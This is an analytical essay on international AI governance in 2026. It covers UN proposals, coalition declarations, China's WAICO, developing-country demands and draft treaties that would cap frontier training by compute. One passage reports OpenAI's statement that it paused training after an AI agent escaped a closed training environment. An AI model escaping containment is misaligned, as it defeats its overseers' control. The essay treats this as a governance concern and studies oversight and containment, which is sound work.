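A framework convention sets out principles and institutions and leaves the demanding duties for later agreements, as the ozone and climate conventions did. Ozone negotiators added targets within two years, but climate negotiators are still arguing about who should cut emissions. An AI convention might therefore be fairly easy to conclude and still leave the hardest bargaining undone.

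On 23 November, at the end of an AI safety summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged governments to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year and to put independent oversight in place, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) describes the framework he wants as "globally inclusive". The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports that countries could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight.

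The next day, he told the Security Council that governments should agree on common baselines for frontier AI and common ways to verify its risks. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) adds that he wanted AI companies held accountable the way aircraft and drug makers are. In the same speech, he called for a "legally binding instrument" on autonomous weapons, a stronger term than the "framework" he asked for on AI risks.

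A year would be very fast by UN standards. Governments adopted the cybercrime treaty five years after voting to begin negotiations, and the tax convention will have taken almost as long if they finish on time. The Dialogue will meet for only two days before the deadline. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will have to take up the proposal. A short agreement on testing and incident reports might still be possible, since many governments have endorsed both in coalition statements.

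### The Finnish and Norwegian Call

Finland and Norway launched one of these statements in New York on 21 September, the day before the General Assembly debate began. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) has 22 signatories representing 20 countries, since two are Finnish and one is the president of the European Commission. The countries include Kenya, South Africa, Singapore, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates, as well as Germany, Canada, Australia and several smaller European states.

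The signatories make three requests:

- Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN members should "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI systems cross capability thresholds.

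None of these requests commits a signatory to a law, a payment or a date. The word "binding" does not appear in the document, although Garekar describes it as a call for binding government oversight. The nearest term is "mandatory", which describes the tests that companies should include in their own protocols.

Jonas Gahr Støre, one of the two initiators and now Norway's prime minister, complained in 2010 that the G20 was a self-appointed group. The group he has helped to form also appointed itself, but any other country's leader can still endorse the Call, and the signatories ask UN members to explore the new institution instead of designing it themselves. The Call therefore fits Falkner's preference for clubs that support a UN process. Because it contains no rules, outsiders also have little reason yet to complain about rules made by a club.

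### The Paris Declaration

Nine governments and nine companies signed the Paris Declaration on 9 November. Of the governments, only Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway had already joined the Call. The others were France, Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Kenya, South Africa and Singapore did not sign this time, leaving Sierra Leone as the only African signatory. The companies were Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia.

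The Government of the Netherlands has published the full text of the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The declaration is more specific than the Call, but most of its promises are qualified.

| Who | What they promise | Qualification |
|---|---|---|
| All signatories | A common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks | No deadline |
| All signatories | Publishing evaluation results in a standard format | Only findings that are not sensitive |
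| Developers | Disclosing known risks and supporting independent evaluation | Evaluation "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements" |
| Developers | Mechanisms to shut a model down, including during training and internal use | Only for operations within their control |
| Governments | Confidential channels for whistleblowers | Only for concerns raised on reasonable grounds |
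| All signatories | Sharing information about serious incidents | They will explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help |

The shutdown promise is the most concrete, since an outsider could in principle check whether a company has a shutdown mechanism. The evaluation promise probably changes less, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft already had agreements with a US government centre to evaluate their models before release, and the wording lets them continue under those agreements. Downs and colleagues would not count compliance with such a promise as evidence of much cooperation.

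The signatories also promise to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities establish or recognise, so the value of the promise depends on what those authorities require. In the United States, where several of the companies have their headquarters, an executive order of June 2026 created a voluntary system for giving the government early access to models and expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. Unless American law changes, the promise will have more effect in places that already have binding rules.

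Neither the Call nor the Paris Declaration is a treaty. No parliament has to ratify them, and a new prime minister or chief executive could abandon either without breaking international law. Like-minded governments have shown that they can produce a text quickly, but not yet that they will accept demanding duties. So far the coalitions include fewer countries than a universal forum without committing them to much more, although friendly governments may go further once they have agreed on how to test a model.

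### The two governments that did not sign

Neither the American nor the Chinese government signed the Call or the Paris Declaration. According to the Panel's figures, all other countries combined have only about a tenth of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers, so the signatories' territory contains at most a small share of what they want to control.

The company signatures in Paris partly make up for this. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft can change how they test models without waiting for Washington. But Google and Meta did not sign, nor did any Chinese developer, and competitors that made no promise could benefit if the signatories slowed down. A voluntary declaration can do little to prevent this form of leakage.

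The American government objects in principle to global governance of AI. On 23 September, France convened the Security Council's first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, and the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic urged governments to cooperate. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Trump has called concern about AI risks a "hoax", according to Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026).

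The United States does support coalitions that promote AI. It leads Pax Silica, a group of 24 signatories that works on supply chains for chips and minerals. At the group's June summit, the United States and 34 other countries signed a joint statement supporting a pro-growth approach to AI. That is 15 more countries than signed the Call at its launch, which suggests that governments that want few rules can find like-minded partners as easily as those that want many.

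China is friendlier to the UN but says less about limits. TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that Chinese officials at the Geneva session presented their country's cheap open-source models as a public good that could reduce inequality, while the Americans argued that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs.

Both governments have signed a broader text, the declaration of a February 2026 AI summit in New Delhi. The Daily Tribune's *Global summit calls for ‘secure, trustworthy and robust AI’* reports that 86 countries endorsed the declaration and that it contained no concrete commitments to regulate. The two governments have also reached a narrow deal with each other on AI incidents, which the Center on International Cooperation describes as separate from both the coalitions and the UN.

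### China's open-door organization

China proposed WAICO on 26 July 2025, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026). Representatives of 29 countries, including China, signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The signatories included Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Seven more countries, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, signed on 31 July (Fudan University, 2026).

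SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) lists 37 WAICO members by early August: 16 in Asia, 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. SESEC, a European project that follows standards policy in China, cites a Chinese estimate that the members cover nearly half of the world's territory and population. Most members have little AI technology of their own.

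A Council of WAICO's members makes the organization's decisions, and a Secretariat carries them out. WAICO's main task is to help developing countries use AI through training, joint research and access to technology. It will also match countries that need AI services with suppliers and support the UN's work on AI. The founding agreement is a treaty, unlike the Call and the Paris Declaration, but none of these priorities would restrict what China or any other member may build.

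Any state can join WAICO, without the screening that outsiders face under the Budapest Convention. The Global Partnership on AI, a mostly Western group founded in 2020, expects its members to share democratic values. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, argue that WAICO appeals to states because it has no such test, and that its founders accept "normative thinness as the price of breadth".

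Guey and colleagues, most of whom work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, scored fifteen AI institutions and texts. They added the weight each gives to sovereignty, development and openness, then subtracted the weight it gives to rights and safety. WAICO scored +2, the UN's Dialogue and Panel scored 0, and the European Union's AI Act scored −2. WAICO and the UN received full marks for attention to the gap between rich and poor countries, while all eight Western-led entries received less. The scores depend on how the researchers read each body's statement of purpose, and they read WAICO's before the final agreement existed.

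A lack of shared norms matters less for an organisation that provides training than for one that has to restrain its members. If Zambia wants help training engineers, it doesn't matter that Belarus has different views on free speech. But admitting members with such different views would be a serious weakness if governments later wanted WAICO to enforce a limit, because its members have agreed on so little about what AI developers should not do.

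WAICO is also less universal in practice than its entry rule suggests. Most states have not joined, and those that join later will find the headquarters and priorities already settled, as developing countries did when they joined the OECD's tax framework. China's president, Xi Jinping, described WAICO as an answer to the call of the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). But India, Nigeria, Bangladesh and the Democratic Republic of Congo are not on SESEC's list. SESEC considers it an open question whether members will have real influence or end up adopting Chinese standards.

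Several governments have avoided choosing between these groups. Kenya, South Africa and Kazakhstan belong to WAICO and also signed the Call. Kazakhstan also joined the American-led Pax Silica, so within four months it had accepted offers from Washington, Shanghai and the Nordic countries. Taking part in several groups is easy while none of them requires much, but it may become harder if one adopts rules that restrict trade with another's members.

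### What developing countries asked for

The September 2026 speeches show how much developing countries disagree about AI. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects statements from governments other than China and the Western AI powers.

| Government | What it said it wanted | Main demand |
|---|---|---|
| Barbados | Rules that every state has had a chance to shape | Voice |
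| South Africa | An African stake in writing the rules | Voice |
| DR Congo | A part in making standards, and a fund to build capacity | Voice and money |
| Pakistan | Slower frontier development that does not restrict access | Access |
| Bangladesh | Technology transfer, skills and affordable technology | Access |
| Nigeria | No surrender of its technological future to fear | Freedom from rules |
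| India | The right to develop its own models in its own way | Freedom from rules |
| Argentina | No regulation in advance of harm | Freedom from rules |

Barbados made the purest argument from input legitimacy. Prime Minister Mia Mottley said that AI will affect every state and so needs "rules that every State has had the opportunity to shape". A coalition's text would fall short of this standard even if it were wise and generous. The UN Dialogue comes closest to meeting this standard, but it has no rules so far.

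The Democratic Republic of Congo made a similar complaint about being left out. Its foreign minister, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, told the Security Council that developing countries should not simply receive standards they had too little part in creating. Dunya News quotes her as saying that they "cannot be reduced to the role of mere users". Her government wanted more than a say in standards. Prime Minister Judith Suminwa Tuluka also backed a proposed capacity-building fund and linked AI infrastructure to her country's critical minerals, including cobalt.

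South Africa also mentioned its minerals, which it wants to process at home before export. Neither government threatened to withhold supplies. But such supplies may give a country with no frontier AI company something to bargain with, just as their future production of CFCs gave China and India influence over the ozone treaty. South Africa's foreign minister made his demand for a stake three days after his president signed the Call, so he evidently did not think signing it had given Africa enough of a role.

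Unlike most of the others, Pakistan took the idea of slowing frontier AI seriously, but its foreign minister, Mohammad Ishaq Dar, warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". He feared that a few countries or companies would use a slowdown to control who gets the technology, much as buyers of nuclear technology accuse its suppliers of doing. A temporary halt to training larger models would have little direct effect on Pakistan, because others build them. Restrictions on buying chips or using existing models would hurt it far more. Pakistan could therefore support a halt to training and oppose restrictions on access. Its membership of WAICO also gives it a second possible source of technology.

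Nigeria sounded much more hostile. "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia," Vice President Kashim Shettima said, reading President Tinubu's statement. He accepted that people could use AI to wage war but emphasized health care, education and farming more. His complaint was about priorities and does not show that Nigeria would reject every safety rule, but a treaty that treated AI mainly as a threat would be hard for its government to defend at home.

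India wanted control over its own AI industry. Its foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, defended "the right of each nation to shape its ecosystem", with its own models and plans for using them. This position could conflict with a limit on frontier AI more directly than Pakistan's demand does, because a country that intends to build powerful models may one day reach the threshold. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, went further than Nigeria or India by objecting to government control over AI innovation in general. He also promised limited liability for companies that operate AI agents.

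These demands call for different responses. An equal vote would meet Barbados's demand but would not help Bangladesh if its people still could not afford the technology. Cheap access to models might satisfy Bangladesh, but India wants to build its own. More generous terms would not persuade Argentina, which objects to the rules themselves.

Governments can also demand more than one thing. At the Bridgetown summit in November, Mottley said every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms, which goes well beyond a say in the rules. Participants also supported an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. They proposed shared regional pools of AI chips to give every country a basic level of computing power, and asked governments, companies, banks and foundations to invest more in the Global South.

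The coalition texts offer little of that money. The signatories of the Call want countries in every region to have access to trusted evaluation, and those of the Paris Declaration want testing methods to be more widely available. Both measures would help a regulator in Nairobi decide whether a model is safe to use, but neither would pay for computers to run one. The two documents contain no financial pledge, whereas the ozone donors had agreed to a fund before China and India joined.

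## Binding limits on frontier AI: whose acceptance is needed and what wins it

None of the AI texts that governments signed in 2025 and 2026 limits what a company may build. A treaty that set such a limit would need a threshold at which developers must stop, a way for other governments to check that they had stopped, and a response if they had not. Two proposals describe such a limit, one in great detail and the other in outline.

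### The two proposals

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a detailed draft treaty that would halt work on artificial superintelligence (AI much smarter than people at every mental task), perhaps for decades. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that fears human extinction if companies build such AI with anything like current methods.

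The draft bases its limits on the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. It prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ operations (a 1 followed by 24 zeros) and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would reach the lower threshold in about a week and the upper one in two years. Anyone with a larger cluster would have to keep it in a registered building that inspectors can enter. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the upper threshold. People could keep using those models but could not train them much further.

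The United States and China would run the system. They would be the first members of an Executive Council that decides by consensus, and each could veto decisions by the technical staff. The Council could amend the treaty without the other parties' agreement. Those parties could only make suggestions and attend a review conference every three years. Under the Montreal Protocol, by contrast, every party can vote on later changes that will bind it.

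Every party would register its large clusters within 120 days. A training run in the monitored range, in any country, would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. A university in Nairobi would therefore need permission from both to train a model on 32 H100s for a week.

If a state broke the rules, the others could impose sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, they could sabotage or bomb its data centres, and the other parties would promise not to retaliate. They could take the same measures against a state that had never joined. Scher and colleagues justify this as self-defence, but it would be a far harsher rule for a club of states to make than a trade ban or an export condition.

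OpenAI published its outline on 30 November 2026. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman want AI labs to agree on how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, but a lab would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each one. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

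OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Better models score lower, and a model that gives the correct next word an average probability of one in eight has a perplexity of about 8. Altman and Brockman did not propose a value for the first limit, a body to check it, or a penalty for labs that ignored it. The agreement they proposed would be among companies, so governments would still have to turn it into a treaty.

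Scher and colleagues would also prefer to limit ability directly, but nobody can confidently predict what a new model will be able to do before it is trained. Inspectors can estimate operations from the number of chips and how long they run. To check perplexity, they would need the model and a test text that its developer had not trained it on. But developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from fewer operations, so the draft also restricts research.

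The draft assumes that governments act before anyone trains an AI that can do much of AI research itself, and that assumption may already be out of date. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges ‘Extreme Caution’ With Pace of AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September 2026 that models could already carry out research projects and would soon be able to improve themselves. Once an AI can do much of the research, governments would have to control how people run models as well as how people train them, which takes more intrusive inspections.

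### Who has to accept a limit

Acceptance would mean different things for different groups. No government has negotiated a binding limit on frontier AI, so the last column of the table is inferred, mostly from the ozone, climate, tax and nuclear cases.

| Who | What they would have to do | What is likeliest to win them |
|---|---|---|
| The United States and China | Ratify, stop their own developers and admit each other's inspectors | Results, above all proof that the other has stopped |
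| States that make chips or host data centres | Track chips, refuse some sales and open sites to inspectors | Payment, mainly in the form of continued trade |
| States where restricted work could move | Find and refuse prohibited projects | Access to chips, backed by pressure, and a voice in the rules |
| Legislatures and publics | Approve the treaty, pass laws and keep them for years | Results, including proof that rivals are bound |
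| Companies | Admit inspectors, obey the law and not relocate | Pressure that applies equally to competitors |

### The United States and China

According to the UN panel, the United States and China together have about nine tenths of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers. A chart by Poleg, with data to August 2026, attributes nearly all the estimated computing used to train frontier models to these two countries. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts China's current share of all AI computing at about 11 percent, measured by power capacity.

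Nobody could pay either government enough to give up such an advantage, and other states have little to threaten them with. Both would have a strong voice in any negotiation. So their acceptance depends on whether their leaders believe that a limit would remove a real danger and that the other side would keep to it. Scher and colleagues wrote that neither government was worried enough in mid-2025. The US position at the UN in September 2026 suggests that the US government still was not.

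*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In 1946, the American Baruch Plan proposed putting all dangerous nuclear activity under an international body. One study in the review concludes that the Soviet Union refused because it saw the plan as a way to cement American dominance. The NPT became possible two decades later, once each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop the weapons from spreading.

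An AI limit could look unfair to both the United States and China. Under the draft, neither country could train a model above 10²⁴ operations, so the United States would give up its lead in building new models, as Scher and colleagues admit. But it would keep about three quarters of the chips for running existing models, which China might see as another Baruch Plan. Both reactions are inferences, since neither government has commented on such terms in detail.

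Verification is probably the best way to ease that suspicion. Scher and colleagues reject voluntary registration because each government would assume the other was hiding chips. Their draft treaty lets both governments keep using their own spies and satellites, and gives them all the information the treaty's staff collect.

### Suppliers, and places where the work could move

A few companies control the supply of advanced AI chips. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* notes that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. Scher and colleagues add that only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing chips, and that two or three companies dominate the memory that AI chips need. A treaty limiting frontier AI therefore needs Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea, a major memory producer, even though none of them is a leading AI developer.

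Taiwan, the most important chip producer, would be hard to include in either kind of forum. It is not a UN member, so it would have no seat in a negotiation open to every member state, and a coalition that included China would have trouble giving it one. Scher and colleagues suggest using nuclear safeguards as a model. Taiwan follows the NPT's principles and admits inspectors under an arrangement with the United States and the IAEA.

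These suppliers would lose business, especially because the Council could cap the number of chips produced each year. France joined the nuclear suppliers partly because Kissinger promised to leave existing contracts alone, so a similar promise about chip orders might help persuade chip suppliers. Data centre hosts have less to lose, because the draft would let most large sites keep running existing models under private ownership, with inspectors present.

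The states that could take in restricted work are harder to identify, because a prohibited training run can be quite small. If sixteen H100s need two years to reach 10²⁴ operations, a thousand need about twelve days. Those thousand chips would draw only 0.7 megawatts, not counting cooling. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably find sites with around 10,000 chips, but are unsure about sites with 1,000. A government that signed the treaty but didn't enforce it could host such a run with a fair chance of escaping notice.

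There is also plenty of capacity to rent. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that frontier developers use less than half of the world's AI computing power, and Europe 2031 lists large data centres planned in Australia, Malaysia and Japan. Multi-gigawatt projects alone total almost 24 gigawatts outside the United States, China and Europe.

The draft treaty's main inducement is that only parties could buy AI chips. This resembles the ozone treaty's trade ban and would probably get most governments to sign. But signing would accomplish less than it does under the ozone treaty, because the AI treaty depends on local officials searching for small clusters. Security Council resolution 1540 also relies on local officials, and pressure is a poor way to make them diligent. Governments that had helped write the rules might plausibly try harder, but no study cited here measures this.

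### Legislatures, publics and companies

A US president needs two thirds of the Senate to ratify a treaty, so 34 senators could stop one. The 95–0 vote before Kyoto suggests that many of them would first ask whether China was bound. A president could bypass the Senate, as Obama did for the Paris Agreement, but the next president could then leave as easily as Trump did. Congress would probably have to act either way. It passed laws to carry out the Montreal Protocol and the chemical weapons treaty, and if the government seized chips, it would owe the owners compensation.

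A successful limit on frontier AI would be hard to defend to voters by its results. Scientists can measure the ozone hole each year, but if a limit on AI prevented a catastrophe, people would see only the medicines and jobs they might have had without it. Scher and colleagues cite a statement from late 2025 in which tens of thousands of people called for a ban on superintelligence until it had "strong public buy-in" and scientists broadly agreed it was safe. The signatories were self-selected, so they may not represent the public. When the 2025 RAND survey asked Americans whom they would trust to run advanced AI, the most common answer was "none of the above".

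Companies cannot ratify a treaty, but they own most of the computing power it would control. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Of the five, only Microsoft signed the Paris Declaration. A limit on training might cost some of these companies less than it would cost OpenAI or Anthropic, because they could still rent out chips for permitted work.

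Developers worry mostly about one another. OpenAI says that it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an AI agent escaped from a closed training environment, and that the pause came "at a real competitive cost". Pachocki expects labs to slow down voluntarily, but Outlook Business reports that he also thinks they cannot deal with the risks alone and wants common standards with governments. A law that stopped every developer at the same point would remove the competitive disadvantage of pausing, so some companies may welcome one. It is unclear whether they still would once a government proposed a specific numerical limit.

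Some proposals would include AI companies in the talks. Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025), in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, recommend two tracks for future AI summits. A core group, chosen by criteria such as AI capability, would discuss the governance of advanced AI, with leading labs as members or observers. A wider set of countries would join a second track on AI's public benefits. This would bring in people who understand the systems, but it could also let a company such as OpenAI discuss frontier limits while excluding countries such as Barbados from that discussion.

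### Is AI moving too fast for universal talks?

The case for haste is strong because a limit that is strict when talks open might be useless by the time they close. The UN took five years to get from a vote on negotiating a cybercrime treaty to a finished text. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of ability fall about threefold each year, or by a factor of 243 over five years. At that rate, a level of ability that took 10²⁴ operations at the start would take about 4 × 10²¹ at the end. That is below the draft's lower threshold, and sixteen H100s could do it in three days.

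But small groups can be slow too. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated on and off for nine years before they signed the START treaty on nuclear arms in 1991. Only two governments were involved, so their number was not the main obstacle. Falkner argues the same about climate.

A universal treaty also doesn't have to settle the thresholds itself. Governments could agree on the purpose, the inspections and a procedure for changing thresholds, then leave the changes to a technical body. The ozone treaty works somewhat like this. The draft goes further by letting its technical director change a threshold immediately in an emergency, although the change would lapse after thirty days without the Council's approval.

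Speed is therefore a good reason for the United States and China to start without waiting for everyone. In one path that Scher and colleagues sketch, a joint declaration by the two governments would be followed by advance notice of large training runs, and only later by a treaty for others to join. But speed does not justify leaving the power to amend that treaty with two governments indefinitely.

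### A coalition without the essential parties

If the twenty countries that signed the Finnish and Norwegian Call agreed to a binding limit among themselves, it would cover at most about a tenth of the world's AI computing power. According to Stanford HAI, world capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Even if the twenty switched off every AI chip they had, growth elsewhere at that rate would replace the loss in about a month. It therefore seems right to conclude that their treaty would have no output legitimacy, because it would achieve almost nothing, and no input legitimacy with the states left out.

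The argument is weaker against other things such a coalition might do. It could develop tests and reporting rules that a later treaty adopts, as the UN cybercrime negotiators adopted much of the Budapest text. It could also have a large effect if it included the right suppliers. The Netherlands signed both the Call and the Paris Declaration, and no country can build the most advanced chip factories without machines from the Dutch company ASML. The Netherlands, South Korea, Japan and Taiwan could in principle slow the growth of computing power everywhere, but they depend heavily on American protection or technology, and the chips already in use would keep running for years.

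A coalition of only the United States and China could get results, at least for a while, but would have no claim to input legitimacy among other countries. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months. A pause by both countries, without enforcement elsewhere, might gain a couple of years. So even the two most powerful parties would eventually need others to cooperate, and Keohane thinks that results then depend on an acceptable process.

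### Are people exposed to a catastrophe owed a say?

The draft treaty's premise that superintelligence could kill everyone strengthens Mia Mottley's argument that every state should help shape the rules on AI. If that is true, people in Bridgetown are in as much danger as people in San Francisco, but people in Bridgetown have no vote in American or Chinese politics.

Yet a company that builds a dangerous system imposes a risk on people who never agreed to it, and a treaty that stops the company removes that risk. If governments needed everyone's consent before acting, a single objector could keep everyone at risk. On this view, people have a much stronger claim to a say before anyone builds superintelligence than before anyone forbids it.

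The distinction doesn't fully answer Mottley, because a limit also imposes burdens. Poor countries might wait longer for better medicine, and a state outside the treaty might have its data centre attacked. Some body must also decide when to lift the limit, which exposes everyone to the risk again. Under the draft, the Executive Council makes that decision.

Altman and Brockman say that society must decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence. Because OpenAI's proposed limits would evolve, society would have to make this decision again at every step. In 2023, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* called for people around the world to set AI's bounds democratically, but said the company did not yet know how to design a mechanism for this. The new proposal repeats the aim, but Constantin's account of it includes no procedure.

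Outsiders can have a say without having a veto. Buchanan and Keohane's standard, for example, would require the treaty body to stay open to challenge from them. The body seems to owe at least that much to people whose governments have no seat, though it may not satisfy a government that wants a vote.

### One vote per state

A UN conference could adopt a limit by a two-thirds majority of 129 votes. The 129 least populous members together have less than a tenth of the world's people. Tuvalu, with about ten thousand people, has the same vote as India, with more than 1.4 billion. Many of the governments casting these votes never won a free election. So support from a large majority of states does not show that most people have agreed to the limit.

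The objection that 193 governments are a poor sample of humanity is a fair response to a common claim about universal forums, but it does not help the case for coalitions. The United States and China would be a worse sample, since together they have about a fifth of the world's population and China does not hold competitive national elections.

The obvious corrections to equal voting also have problems. If votes followed population, China and India would have about a third of them and small island states would have almost none. Counting only elected governments would exclude China, without which the treaty would fail. Equal votes give weak states some protection against strong ones, and were never meant to measure world opinion. A state that loses the vote can still decline to ratify.

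A treaty can, however, set more than one test for entry into force. Kyoto required both a minimum number of ratifications and a minimum share of emissions. An AI treaty might, to use illustrative figures, require ratification by sixty states that together have half the world's people and 90 percent of its AI computing power. The population test would stop a group of small states from claiming to speak for humanity. The computing test would give the United States a veto over entry into force, but the treaty could not work without the United States anyway.

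### Lighter duties without a grace period

The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries ten more years to make their cuts. That was tolerable because CFCs do damage roughly in proportion to how much is released, and these countries released little. But a single AI system with a dangerous capability might be enough to cause the harm, and a country with a ten-year exemption would attract every developer that wanted to continue. The prohibition itself therefore has to begin everywhere at once. It still makes sense to give developing countries extra time to set up a regulator or compile a register. For these tasks, the draft gives every party the same 120 days or sets no separate schedule.

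One way to lighten the burden is to set the threshold where few states would reach it. The draft's upper threshold is too low for this. At 2025 prices, the thousand H100s that could reach it in twelve days would cost about $31 million, which many middle-income countries could afford. Reaching a threshold of 10²⁶ operations in the same time would take 100,000 chips, costing about $3 billion, so most governments could accept that limit without changing their plans. But it would give up much of the safety margin. If training efficiency triples each year, developers will need only 10²⁴ operations after about four years to match what 10²⁶ achieves now.

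Either threshold would improve on Kyoto's fixed list of countries, because it would cover a new developer as soon as that developer became large enough. India might still object that the rule stopped it just as its own models were becoming competitive.

Access to safe models and computing power could compensate for some of this. Hatz describes Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" proposal, in which member states would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits widely and together restrict key supplies to states that stayed out. The dispute over nuclear exports suggests that a vague promise of benefits would not be enough, since the NPT contains one and buyers and suppliers still disagree about what it means. A treaty could state how much computing power each party may use and at what price, and bar suppliers from adding conditions later. Bangladesh asked for affordable technology, so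 such terms might win its support. They would appeal less to a government that wants to build frontier models itself.

Some parties would probably also complain about the cost of enforcement. Under the draft, the Council's members pay for the central staff, but every party has to locate its own chips and run an agency to police research. A fund like the ozone treaty's Multilateral Fund could cover those extra costs and train officials. The treaty could also employ inspectors from many countries, so that an international team could approve the training run in Nairobi while American and Chinese inspectors concentrated on each other's largest sites.

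Seats on the governing body are the most difficult concession. Under the draft, the Council can grow but decides by consensus, so every new member would bring another veto. An alternative would be to adapt the ozone treaty's separate majorities for developing and other countries. A small council could tighten a limit at once but would need a majority in both groups to loosen it. The United States and China could keep their vetoes, and the rest of the world would have a say in loosening limits, the decision that exposes it to the most risk. But some governments might abuse this power by withholding their votes to win unrelated favours, as India's critics suspect it of doing at the WTO, and so keep a limit in place after the reasons for it had gone.
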